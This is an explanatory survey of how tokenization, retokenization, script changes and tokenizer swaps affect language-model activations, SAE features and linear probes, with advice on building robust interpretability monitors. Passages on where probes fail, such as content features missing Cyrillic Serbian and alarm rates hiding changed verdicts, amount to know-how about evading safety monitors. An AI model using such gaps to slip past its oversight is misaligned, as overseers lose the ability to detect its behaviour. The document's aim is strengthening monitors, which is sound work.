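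The two splits make a useful pair, because they differ only in the first piece. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "err|or" and replaced one vector, the output of attention at "or" in layer 1, with the vector from the run on "po|or". (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second.) They then let the rest of the network run and measured how closely the result resembled "poor". Over more than 6,000 pairs of this kind, the similarity was 0.44 without the replacement and 0.69 with it, while a successful split reached 0.91. The single vector had closed

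(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

of the gap. The model's predictions of the next token moved with it, and a vector from an unrelated word had almost no effect on them.

Attention also draws on the preceding token in ordinary text, so this result might have had nothing to do with assembling words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter made the same replacement in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". They needed a slightly different measure that works for both kinds of pair, and on it the replacement closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for the ordinary word pairs.

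For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Replacing the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position by itself, closed 53%. Attention thus brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with what is already there.

In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along, which takes more layers. Llama 2 7B had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces, but only by layer 6 for words in six. Eleven other models showed the same two steps, at depths that depended on how the model represents word order. Six of the twelve models use rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. They reached 80% by layers 1 to 3 for two pieces and layers 5 to 6 for four. Five older models, which learn a separate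 vector for each position in the text, took until layers 5 to 10 for two pieces and layers 11 to 17 for four.

The assembly doesn't always succeed. When Llama 2 7B receives "ad|vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the whole word. After "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". All of these words also exist as single tokens, because the method compares the split word with an intact version. Rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits may behave differently.

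### Some languages suffer more than others

Most of this evidence comes from English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the accuracy tests in 27 languages on six tasks. With random segmentations, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average 23.8% of its performance with canonical tokenization, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. English was among the more stable languages. Performance tended to drop more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

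The position of the token boundaries matters in itself. When Ghosh and Jyothi allowed only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, most of the loss remained, so longer sequences are not its main cause.

They also tested activations directly, by taking the last layer's activation at the last token of a sentence and using cosine similarity to search for the sentence's translation. Retokenizing made the search less accurate in all three models. Accuracy fell most for Thai and comparatively little for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Gemma-3-12B, whose task performance had dropped the least, was especially sensitive to retokenizing in this test. A developer therefore can't infer from stable answers that the activations are stable too, at least in the last layer.

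Nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, are missing from the main comparison because the Qwen tokenizer already cuts their text almost into single characters, leaving hardly any finer segmentation to try. More generally, retokenization can mimic a tokenizer that cuts text more finely, but it can do little to mimic one like Qwen3.5's, whose larger vocabulary contains longer tokens that the old model never had.

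### Training on varied segmentations

A developer can also train a model on several segmentations of the same text. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which word ends in "o". After fine-tuning on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0% correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were segmented randomly. After fine-tuning on randomly split tokens, it scored 94.8%, and the drop shrank to half a point. This training also brought the activations for different segmentations of the same word closer together, which is desirable for anyone using a probe.

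That result may not carry over to broader tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each in up to 30 copies, and tested it in all the languages in their study. When the copies were segmented in different ways, accuracy on randomly segmented questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But accuracy on canonically segmented questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random segmentation barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on 30 identical canonical copies produced much of the same gain, raising accuracy on randomly segmented questions to 73.7%. Fine-tuning improved the model's performance on the task but hardly reduced its sensitivity to segmentation. The two studies may differ because the first used much more training data or because its task was narrow.

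Varying segmentation from the start of training can make a model worse at predicting canonically segmented text. Steger and colleagues pretrained a very small model, with 50 million parameters, with and without varied segmentation. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict. Varied training lowered perplexity from 475 to 30 on text with many split tokens but raised it from 30 to 53 on canonical text, partly because the model had learned to assign probability to split tokens there too.

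Someone who only wants a reliable monitor can leave the model unchanged and add retokenized copies of the labelled examples when training the probe. This is simpler than fine-tuning the model, which changes the activations and can make an old probe unreliable.

### Where to attach a probe

None of these seven studies tested whether a concept probe or SAE feature built on canonical text still works on retokenized text. They measured accuracy, distances between activations, or whether the model had rebuilt a word. The advice below is therefore inferred from how activations behave, and anyone who relies on a monitor should test the advice on that monitor.

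The probe should read a layer after the model has assembled its words but before the final layer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, that means roughly layers 8 to 30. Words split into six pieces took six layers to assemble, so starting at layer 8 leaves a small margin. The upper limit comes from Busigin and Pinter, who found in all twelve models that the similarity between activations tracks the model's predictions best near the second-to-last layer and much less well in the last. Llama-3.2-3B recovers words late, which is a reason to try several layers within this range.

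The choice of position matters as much. In these language models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones. If "revolution" is split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", the activation at "re" cannot represent the whole word. A feature that normally fires on "revolution" should be silent at "re" and, if the model successfully combines the pieces, fire at "ution". Tests should therefore compare the last token of each word, because comparing only the first would make the feature seem to have disappeared.

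The marker that closes the user's turn is a good choice for a property of the whole prompt because it comes after every word and, unlike the last token of the text, stays the same however the prompt is tokenized.

A basic test scores each prompt under, say, 20 segmentations and records the average shift, the spread and the number of changed verdicts. It should include mild segmentations with a low p, since uniform samples are much harsher than most real changes of tokenizer. It should also count the changed verdicts in each direction separately. Li and colleagues found that gains and losses on individual inputs cancel out in average accuracy, and the same can happen with alarm rates. If ten prompts start to trigger a monitor and ten others stop, the rate stays the same.

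Busigin and Pinter also trained a linear probe on early activations of Llama 2 7B to predict, for a single input, whether the model would rebuild a split word. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and, when trained on words in sentences, 0.97. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because they compare only the most and least successful fifths of the splits. Still, such a probe could run beside a monitor and flag prompts where a low score from the monitor deserves less trust.

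## The same sentence in another script

Writing a sentence in a second script changes the input more than retokenizing it does, because the characters change as well as the tokens, though the words stay the same. If people use both scripts, the model was trained on both kinds of token, which isn't true of most random segmentations. As with retokenization, the model and its SAE stay the same.

Serbian suits this experiment because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and a fixed rule converts the Cyrillic into Latin. For example, "Београд је главни град Србије." becomes "Beograd je glavni grad Srbije." ("Belgrade is the capital of Serbia"). Each Cyrillic letter becomes one Latin letter or a fixed pair, such as "nj" for "њ". Letters that look alike, such as the "e" in both versions, have different character codes, so the two versions share only the spaces and the final full stop.

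### Thirty sentences in five models

In March 2026, Karne gave five Gemma 3 models 30 short sentences in both Latin and Cyrillic script, along with a paraphrase of each and an unrelated sentence. Karne measured overlap as the Jaccard index of the SAE features active at the last token. Averaged over models and layers, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, against the baseline of 0.28. It was 0.47 when the sentence was paraphrased as well as written in the other script. The paraphrase comparison guards against memorisation, because the training data may include the same news story in both alphabets but probably does not include a Latin original alongside a Cyrillic paraphrase.

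The last column of the table gives the share of the possible gain over the baseline.

| Model size | Same sentence, other script | Unrelated sentence, other script | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 51% |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.21 | 56% |

The raw overlap rose modestly with model size while the baseline halved, so most of the improvement came from unrelated sentences sharing fewer features. On average, changing the script altered the features less than rewording the sentence in the same script, but this also depended on model size. In the smallest model, a Serbian sentence shared more features with its paraphrase in the same script (about 0.61) than with itself in the other script (0.50). The two overlaps were roughly equal at one billion parameters,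 and from four billion the sentence shared more features with itself in the other script than with its paraphrase.

### Script, wording, language and meaning

Karne's larger study, from June 2026, used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each appeared in English, Russian and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. The study covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B and changed one property at a time.

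At layer 31, the average text had about 22 active features. If two texts have 22 each and their overlap is J, they share 44J/(1 + J) features.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Features shared out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
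| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

The fourth row is the best evidence that some features respond to meaning, since an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share little else. Their feature overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers but averaged 0.39, only 30% of the way from the baseline for unrelated sentences to complete overlap.

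Karne also tested whether token counts explain the results. The Cyrillic version of a sentence took 45 tokens on average and the Latin version 39.5, but the difference in count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences, so longer sequences are not the main cause of the differences. The test can't rule out an effect of tokenization, because it had no pair with the same tokens for comparison.

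### Labels that fail in Serbian

An overlap of 0.73 leaves about three of 22 features unmatched on each side, and the other 19 don't help someone who monitors one of those three. So Karne then tested individual features using their automatic labels.

The test began with features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne looked up their labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, and used a language model to discard features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining features had labels that described content, such as "musical instruments". The table gives their miss rates on other versions of the same sentence.

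| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English (30.1%, averaged over the two scripts, versus 7.3%). A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features missed the Latin script instead, such as one labelled "diseases and conditions", which fired only on the Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases.

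Karne points out that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the study selected features that already worked in English and Russian. The gap between the two Serbian scripts is a fairer measure, since the study used neither script to select features. It is also more surprising, because the words are identical. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. One estimate is that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The order of the miss rates fits these figures, but nobody has varied the training data to test the explanation.

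Many of the misses may be due to faulty labels. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's own strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on three of the four versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Given that label, the feature was arguably correct not to fire on the fourth.

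With either fault, someone who chooses a feature for a monitor because its label reads "violent content" and tests it in English learns little about how it behaves in Serbian, and nothing in the label shows this limitation. However, the study tested everyday topics and no safety monitors, and a probe trained on examples in both scripts might do much better.

### Romanized text

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, April 2026) seems to contradict the high overlap between scripts. The researchers used a program to romanize text (convert it into Latin letters) in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and looked for features and individual neurons associated with each language.

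To find them, they measured how often a feature is active in each language. Let P_k be the share of tokens in language k on which it fires, and p_k that share divided by the sum over all languages. The entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

is zero for a feature that fires in one language only. With the 11 languages of this experiment, it reaches log 11 ≈ 2.4 for a feature that fires equally often in all of them. Verma and colleagues kept the features with low entropy. They ran the selection once on native-script text and again on romanized text, then compared the two lists.

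The lists had little in common, with an overlap of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which doesn't change the script, gave an overlap of about 0.60. The overlap between the features for romanized text and those for English was also close to zero. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models process different scripts through separate sets of units, even when they understand both.

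The researchers took the neurons that were selective for Hindi only in its native script and replaced their activations with averages from English text. Llama-3.2-1B then often switched from Hindi to fluent English, so these neurons evidently help determine which language the model writes in.

### Script as a direction

In *The Latin Substrate* (May 2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues tested how easily a linear probe can tell native script from romanized text. They used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each written both ways, and trained a probe at every layer on activations averaged over all positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the late ones.

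The low starting accuracy is odd because the two versions of a sentence share almost no tokens, so even their starting vectors should be separable. The probe may have performed poorly because early activations are small, in which case its low accuracy doesn't show that they lack information about script. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from another developer, the probe did well at most layers. Cosine similarity gives less ambiguous evidence that the representations of the native and romanized versions diverge, since it fell with depth.

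The same study moved a model from one script to the other. At each layer, the researchers computed

v = (m_Latin − m_native) / ‖m_Latin − m_native‖

where m_Latin and m_native are the average activations for the two scripts. Adding a multiple of v at every layer while the model wrote its answer usually switched Hindi output from Devanagari to Latin letters, and subtracting it did the reverse, with the meaning largely intact. A vector built only from Hindi and Arabic also pushed Russian, Greek and Japanese output into Latin script.

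This result is compatible with a high overlap of features. Suppose that changing the script only adds the same vector, s·u, to every activation. A probe along u would then identify the script perfectly, while every SAE feature whose encoder row is perpendicular to u would fire exactly as before. The scores from a monitor with direction w would all shift by s(w·u) in the new script, which preserves the ranking within each script but can move scores across the alarm threshold. Real scripts differ by more than one vector, as the misses in Serbian show, but Gurgurov and colleagues' steering suggests that a good part of the difference has this form. A separate threshold for each script would correct for that part.

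### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains little of the gap between the Serbian and romanized results. Overlap grows with size in both, but the gap remains when the models are the same size. Karne repeated the Serbian comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and found an overlap of 0.48 between scripts. The romanization study found 0.25 on Llama-3-8B, a closely related model.

The naturalness of the script probably explains more. Serbians write in both alphabets every day, whereas the output of a romanization program often differs from what people type. Models also understand such output less well. Romanizing the source text lowered Llama-3-8B's score for translation into English (where 1 is a perfect match) from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. Verma and colleagues take such scores as proof that the models understand romanized text. Their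 conclusion is convincing for Russian but hardly at all for Japanese, where much of the meaning may never have reached the features.

Other studies also point to familiarity. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models the same health questions in Indian languages in both native and Latin script, and their scores were an average of 5.4 points lower on the Latin versions. Training can remove most of this kind of gap. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), models trained from the start on romanized Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Vietnamese did about as well as models trained on the native script. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because some experiments find shared concepts in romanized text too. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, describes work by Saji and colleagues in which models encoded concepts identically for native and romanized input.

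The main explanation for the conflict is how the romanization study selected features. It listed an SAE feature only if the feature was active in at least 98% of the sentences and on at least 10% of the tokens in some language. This excludes features for topics such as diseases or musical instruments, because most sentences are about something else. Features for an alphabet, common word endings or very frequent words can meet the thresholds, and these should change with the script. The low overlap is therefore almost no evidence about whether features for content survive a change of script.

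A feature's absence from the romanized Hindi list doesn't show that it stopped firing. A feature that fires on 12% of tokens in native-script Hindi and 8% in romanized Hindi drops off the list but is still quite active. A feature can also drop off because it now fires on romanized Marathi too and is no longer selective for Hindi.

### The final full stop

The choice of which tokens to read may bias the results in the opposite direction. Verma and colleagues counted every token and Gurgurov and colleagues averaged over all of them, but Karne read only the last. Of the 20 English sentences that the June study prints in full, 19 end in a full stop and one ends in a quotation mark. Conversion to the Latin alphabet doesn't change punctuation, so the last token was probably the same in both scripts for most Serbian pairs. Neither of Karne's papers discusses this, and the March paper states that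 the two scripts share no tokens.

The pattern across layers supports the suspicion. In the lowest layers, an activation still depends mostly on its own token, so if the last tokens were word endings in two alphabets, the overlap between scripts should start low and rise. Karne found that it was high from the early layers and fell sharply only near the output, as a shared full stop would produce.

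Some of the shared features may therefore be features for full stops. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven SAE features whose labels describe the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Such features can't explain why the same sentence in two scripts shares more features than two unrelated sentences do, because the unrelated sentences presumably end in full stops too. Full-stop features are more likely to be among the five or so that unrelated sentences share.

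The baseline would not remove a subtler effect. The full stop is the first position at which the whole sentence is available, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) hypothesises that its activation encodes the entire sentence before it. Some evidence suggests that models use punctuation this way. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models collect the sentiment of the preceding words at commas and full stops, which are sometimes more important to the model's answer than the words themselves. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations in the later layers of GPT-2 to zero at almost all positions other than full stops and question marks, and the model could still answer questions. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model, where punctuation was sufficient in three layers but was not both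 sufficient and necessary in any layer.

If Gemma 3 does collect the meaning of a sentence at the full stop, Karne measured the effect of script where it should be weakest. The full stop is the same token in both versions, and features for Cyrillic or Latin letters are unlikely to fire there. The overlap could be much lower at the words themselves. However, script was still the mildest of the changes under mean pooling, which counts against such a large difference, although the mean-pooling results were erratic.

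A researcher could easily test this by deleting the final full stop and repeating the comparison, or by comparing the last token of each word, by which point the model should have assembled the whole word. The result would have different implications for different kinds of monitor. A probe applied to the marker that closes the user's turn has the same advantage as Karne's measurement, because the marker is identical in every script. A monitor that takes the highest score over all tokens also scores the words themselves, so high overlap at the end of the sentence is poor evidence that this monitor will work in a second script.

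## Features that depend on the tokenizer

A model trained with a new tokenizer may never receive some of the tokens that the old model's features respond to. If a feature fires only on the fragment "icillin" and the new tokenizer keeps "amoxicillin" whole, the feature has no token to fire on. A feature for medical advice in general should be at less risk. Before training the new model, a developer can use the old model and the two tokenizers to make a first guess at which features are at risk.

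### Features for a single token

The likeliest losses are features that respond to one token and little else. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for them among 3.9 million SAE features in six models. Their main search took the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and applied three tests. The first compares the two highest activations, v₁ and v₂, and requires

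(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3

The second requires at least 60% of the 20 tokens to be the same word or variants of it, such as "Egyptian" and "Egyptians". The third requires the token to start with a space, to exclude word fragments.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features (0.12%) passed. The study reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in one layer. Without the third test, 4,227 passed, so more than nine in ten of the features dominated by a single token respond to something other than the start of a word, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. A new tokenizer is most likely to disturb these features, and the study's main results exclude them.

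Of the 364 features, 331 were in GPT-2's first layer, where an activation still depends mostly on its own token. In Gemma 2 2B, only 3% of the single-token features were in the first layer, and the rest were spread over the later layers. But the Gemma counts come from a second search, which compares each feature's decoder column with the model's token embeddings and keeps only the top 1% of features in each layer. This limits each layer to 164 features, and the first twelve layers have between 82 and 157 each, so the even spread is largely a result of the method.

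The choice of search also affects comparisons between SAE families. The activation-based search found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, while the decoder-based search found 2,872 in Llama 3.1 8B alone, each of which fired on its token. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero count to a conversion step in LlamaScope that changes the distribution of activations.

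Single-token features affect the output. Removing them significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding token in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one set of SAEs. A new model whose vocabulary lacks the token has no such score, so the same test can't be run on it.

The study also compared the automatic labels of GPT-2 and Gemma features. Of the 364 GPT-2 features, 87 (24%) had a Gemma counterpart with a similar label. The rate was 33% for proper nouns and 14% for function words. These rates don't measure how many features survive a change of tokenizer, because the comparison uses labels rather than the features' behaviour, GPT-2 and Gemma differ in far more than their tokenizers, and some features would have no match even between two SAEs for the same model.

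### Features that rely on a few tokens

A feature with an abstract label can also depend on particular tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues measure this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) with a token concentration ratio, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. A feature with a ratio of 0.9 mostly detects a short list of tokens. The ratio was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, which is a reason to look for abstract features there.

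Ma and colleagues then tested whether a few tokens were enough to activate features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the ordinary text a few of the tokens that each feature responded to most strongly. In the main experiments, between 45 and 90 of the 100 features became significantly more active, counting small effects, and between 23 and 66 showed a large effect. They also examined 248 of the features that had not responded, using a language model to reword reasoning passages and to write text that only sounded like reasoning. None of the 248 tracked reasoning reliably.

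The paper also gives a theoretical reason why SAEs pick up such cues. Suppose reasoning adds to an activation a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and a second part spread at random over many directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. In the ideal sparse code, the penalty λ‖z‖₁ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. Let both parts have a typical length of 1, let the second be spread over 100 directions, and let λ = 0.4. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. The second part's coefficients are typically about 0.1 before shrinkage, half the cut-off, so most become zero and only about 1% of that part's squared length remains. Real SAE training is messier, but the example shows how an SAE can represent the cue word while losing most of the signal for the reasoning itself, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

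A feature for "wait" is a poor detector of reasoning, but a new tokenizer may not harm it, because the word is short and common and most large English vocabularies probably include it as one token. A high concentration ratio is therefore evidence that a feature relies on a few tokens, but not that it depends on the tokenizer.

### Estimating a feature's exposure

To check for the second problem, a developer can run both tokenizers on the same sample of text and mark every old token whose exact characters do not form a single token under the new one. If z_t is the feature's activation at position t in the old model, its exposed share is

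(sum of z_t over marked positions) / (sum of z_t over all positions)

Here is an invented feature for medicines.

| Old token | Share of activation | Under the new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| " tablets" | 40% | the same token |
| " paracetamol" | 25% | " par" + "acetamol" |
| "icillin" | 20% | part of " amoxicillin" |
| All others | 15% | the same tokens |

The exposed share is 25 + 20 = 45%, but the two exposed tokens don't matter equally. The new model will probably rebuild "paracetamol" from its pieces, as Llama 2 7B does with many split words, so a counterpart of the old feature could fire on the last piece. The new tokenizer has no "icillin" token, so if the new model has a feature for penicillins, it will have learned it from whole names.

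This screening test helps the developer decide which features to test first, but no study has checked how well it predicts survival. The new model may lack a match for a feature with a low share, or have one for a feature with a high share. If the new tokenizer mostly splits the old tokens into smaller pieces, the developer can also feed those pieces directly to the old model.

### SAEs trained on longer passages

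If SAEs favour words because they reconstruct one token position at a time, one remedy is to train them on longer stretches of text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations within each chunk:

μ = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L

The Mean-Chunk version encodes μ and reconstructs it, while the Cross-Chunk version encodes μ and predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so the only information the first contains about the second is what the passages have in common, which is more often a topic than an exact phrase.

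The baselines were SAEs trained on single positions from the same text, with dictionaries of the same size. A blinded judge looked at the strongest examples for 1,000 random features of each SAE. For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the features had a consistent meaning that no simple surface pattern explained, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, a standard token-level design. Cross-Chunk was best at matching chunks from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the correct chunk among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

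The most relevant result concerns backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait" from passages but kept the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%. On the original passages, a token-level SAE had the highest detection rate across the types of reasoning tested.

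The same paper reports a combined score that averages the detection rate without cue words and the rate of correctly ignoring cue words in passages without reasoning. A detector that never fires would score 50% (0% on the first rate and 100% on the second), so the combined score is less impressive than it looks. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, and a hybrid of the two chunk designs scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three settings.

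All of this work used one model with one tokenizer. Features for whole passages plausibly depend less on where words are split, but the average still gives more weight to words that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. A model with a different tokenizer would also need its own SAE, and at best the same kinds of concept would reappear there. Chunk features can also only flag a passage, without identifying the words responsible.

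### Periodic patterns in numbers

Tokenizers differ greatly in how they cut numbers, and the properties of numbers are easy to check. Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, took the embedding e(n) of each of these N = 1,000 tokens and computed

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The power ‖F_ν‖² is large when the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every 1/ν numbers. Every language model examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so on average, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. The peaks also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

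Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained linear probes to read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, this is the last digit of n. Guessing is right 1/T of the time, so they report κ, the share of the possible gain in accuracy over guessing that a probe achieves (0 for guessing, 100% for a perfect probe). In a transformer, the probe for the last digit reached κ = 85%, or 87% accuracy. In an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary, the probe stayed at chance, although the LSTM's period-10 pattern had more power than the transformer's.

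Changing the training text had a similar effect. The peaks remained in every row of this table, but the probe's success fell from high to nothing.

| Training text for the transformer | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| Model sees at most 64 tokens at once | 72.0% |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0% |
| Model sees two tokens at once | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
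| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, also mattered. The same transformer reached 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with AdamW.

### Why a probe can miss a visible period

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that separates the two measurements. Group the numbers by remainder, let μ_r be the average embedding of the group with remainder r, and let μ be the average of all embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Then

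Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖²

The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are. A probe classifies individual numbers, so its accuracy also depends on how widely each group is scattered around its average.

The first half of the theorem, that without any such power no linear probe can beat guessing, is slightly too strong. If three even numbers have embeddings −2, 1 and 1, and three odd numbers have 2, −1 and −1, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly. The statement holds for logistic regression, which the study used to train its linear probes, because when the averages and group sizes are equal, the best fit sets every weight to zero.

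The second half says that the power can be as large as you like while every linear probe stays arbitrarily close to guessing. The proof gives each number a one-dimensional embedding. Write n = r + 10m, so that 987 has r = 7 and m = 98, and set

e(n) = A·r + B·m

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, e(n) lies between 7 and 7.1 for all numbers ending in 7 and between 8 and 8.1 for those ending in 8, and a linear probe can identify every last digit correctly. With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is just n. Numbers ending in 7 now average 502 and those ending in 8 average 503, which are still 1 apart, so Φ₁₀ is unchanged. But a linear probe can only divide the number line into ten intervals, one for each digit, and any long interval contains all the last digits about equally, so the probe can get at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

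The ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them is about 9,900 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

In the extreme example, where e(n) = n, the power at period 10 does not stand out from the power at nearby periods, so the proof covers only the amount of power, not visible peaks. The LSTM does have clear peaks, but a probe cannot use them because the periodic pattern in its embeddings lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit vary a great deal.

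A matching spectrum is therefore not evidence that a feature survived a change of tokenizer. A native probe is better evidence, and its results on large models are reassuring. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 all reached at least 98%. These models do not all use the same tokenizer. GPT-2's has single tokens for only 819 of the integers below 1,000, while Llama 3's has single tokens for all of them.

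Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which the tokenizers split into two or three tokens. Probes on a middle layer at the last token again recovered the last digit almost perfectly (98% or more). The last token always contains the last digit, which makes this result less surprising. Recovering the remainder modulo 1,000 is harder whenever the last token holds fewer than three digits, and on that test κ ranged from 88% to 99%.

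### Addition with one token or several

Fu and colleagues found the clearest effect of tokenization when they trained transformers from scratch only on addition. One group of models added numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. The other added numbers below 1,000 whose sum was also below 1,000, so each number was a single token. They trained each group with two optimizers and two random seeds.

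To add two nine-digit numbers, the model has to produce three output tokens. Numbering the tokens from the right, each is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

where γ_i is the carry from the token to its right, either 0 or 1. Take 123,456,789 + 456,789,345. The rightmost tokens give 789 + 345 = 1,134, so the model must output 134 and carry 1. The middle tokens give 456 + 789 + 1 = 1,246, which is 246 and another carry. The leftmost give 123 + 456 + 1 = 580, and the answer is 580,246,134.

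Every output token is thus a remainder modulo 1,000. Since 1,000 = 2³ × 5³, patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 suit the task. These models also use the same embeddings for input and output, so training them to compute remainders directly shapes the probed embeddings. Under both optimizers, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect.

In the single-token task, no sum wraps around. The training examples would be the same if the arithmetic were modulo 1,111, so they don't favour periods that divide 1,000. The probes stayed near chance, and the positions of the peaks depended on the optimizer and the seed. With AdamW, the model learned to add unseen pairs with one seed but not the other.

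These tasks differed in more than token count. The numbers were also shorter, and only about 500,000 different sums exist, so the model went through them roughly 1,000 times. A follow-up experiment removed the difference in number length by using six-digit addition throughout and changing only the tokenizer. The periods and the readable remainders appeared with three digits per token, but neither appeared with up to six. However, the second tokenizer needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one appears far less often in training, which could explain part of the failure.

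The base of the number system also mattered. Six-digit addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can split a base-15 problem into independent parts for 3 and 5, but can't split a base-16 problem this way because 16 is a power of 2.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

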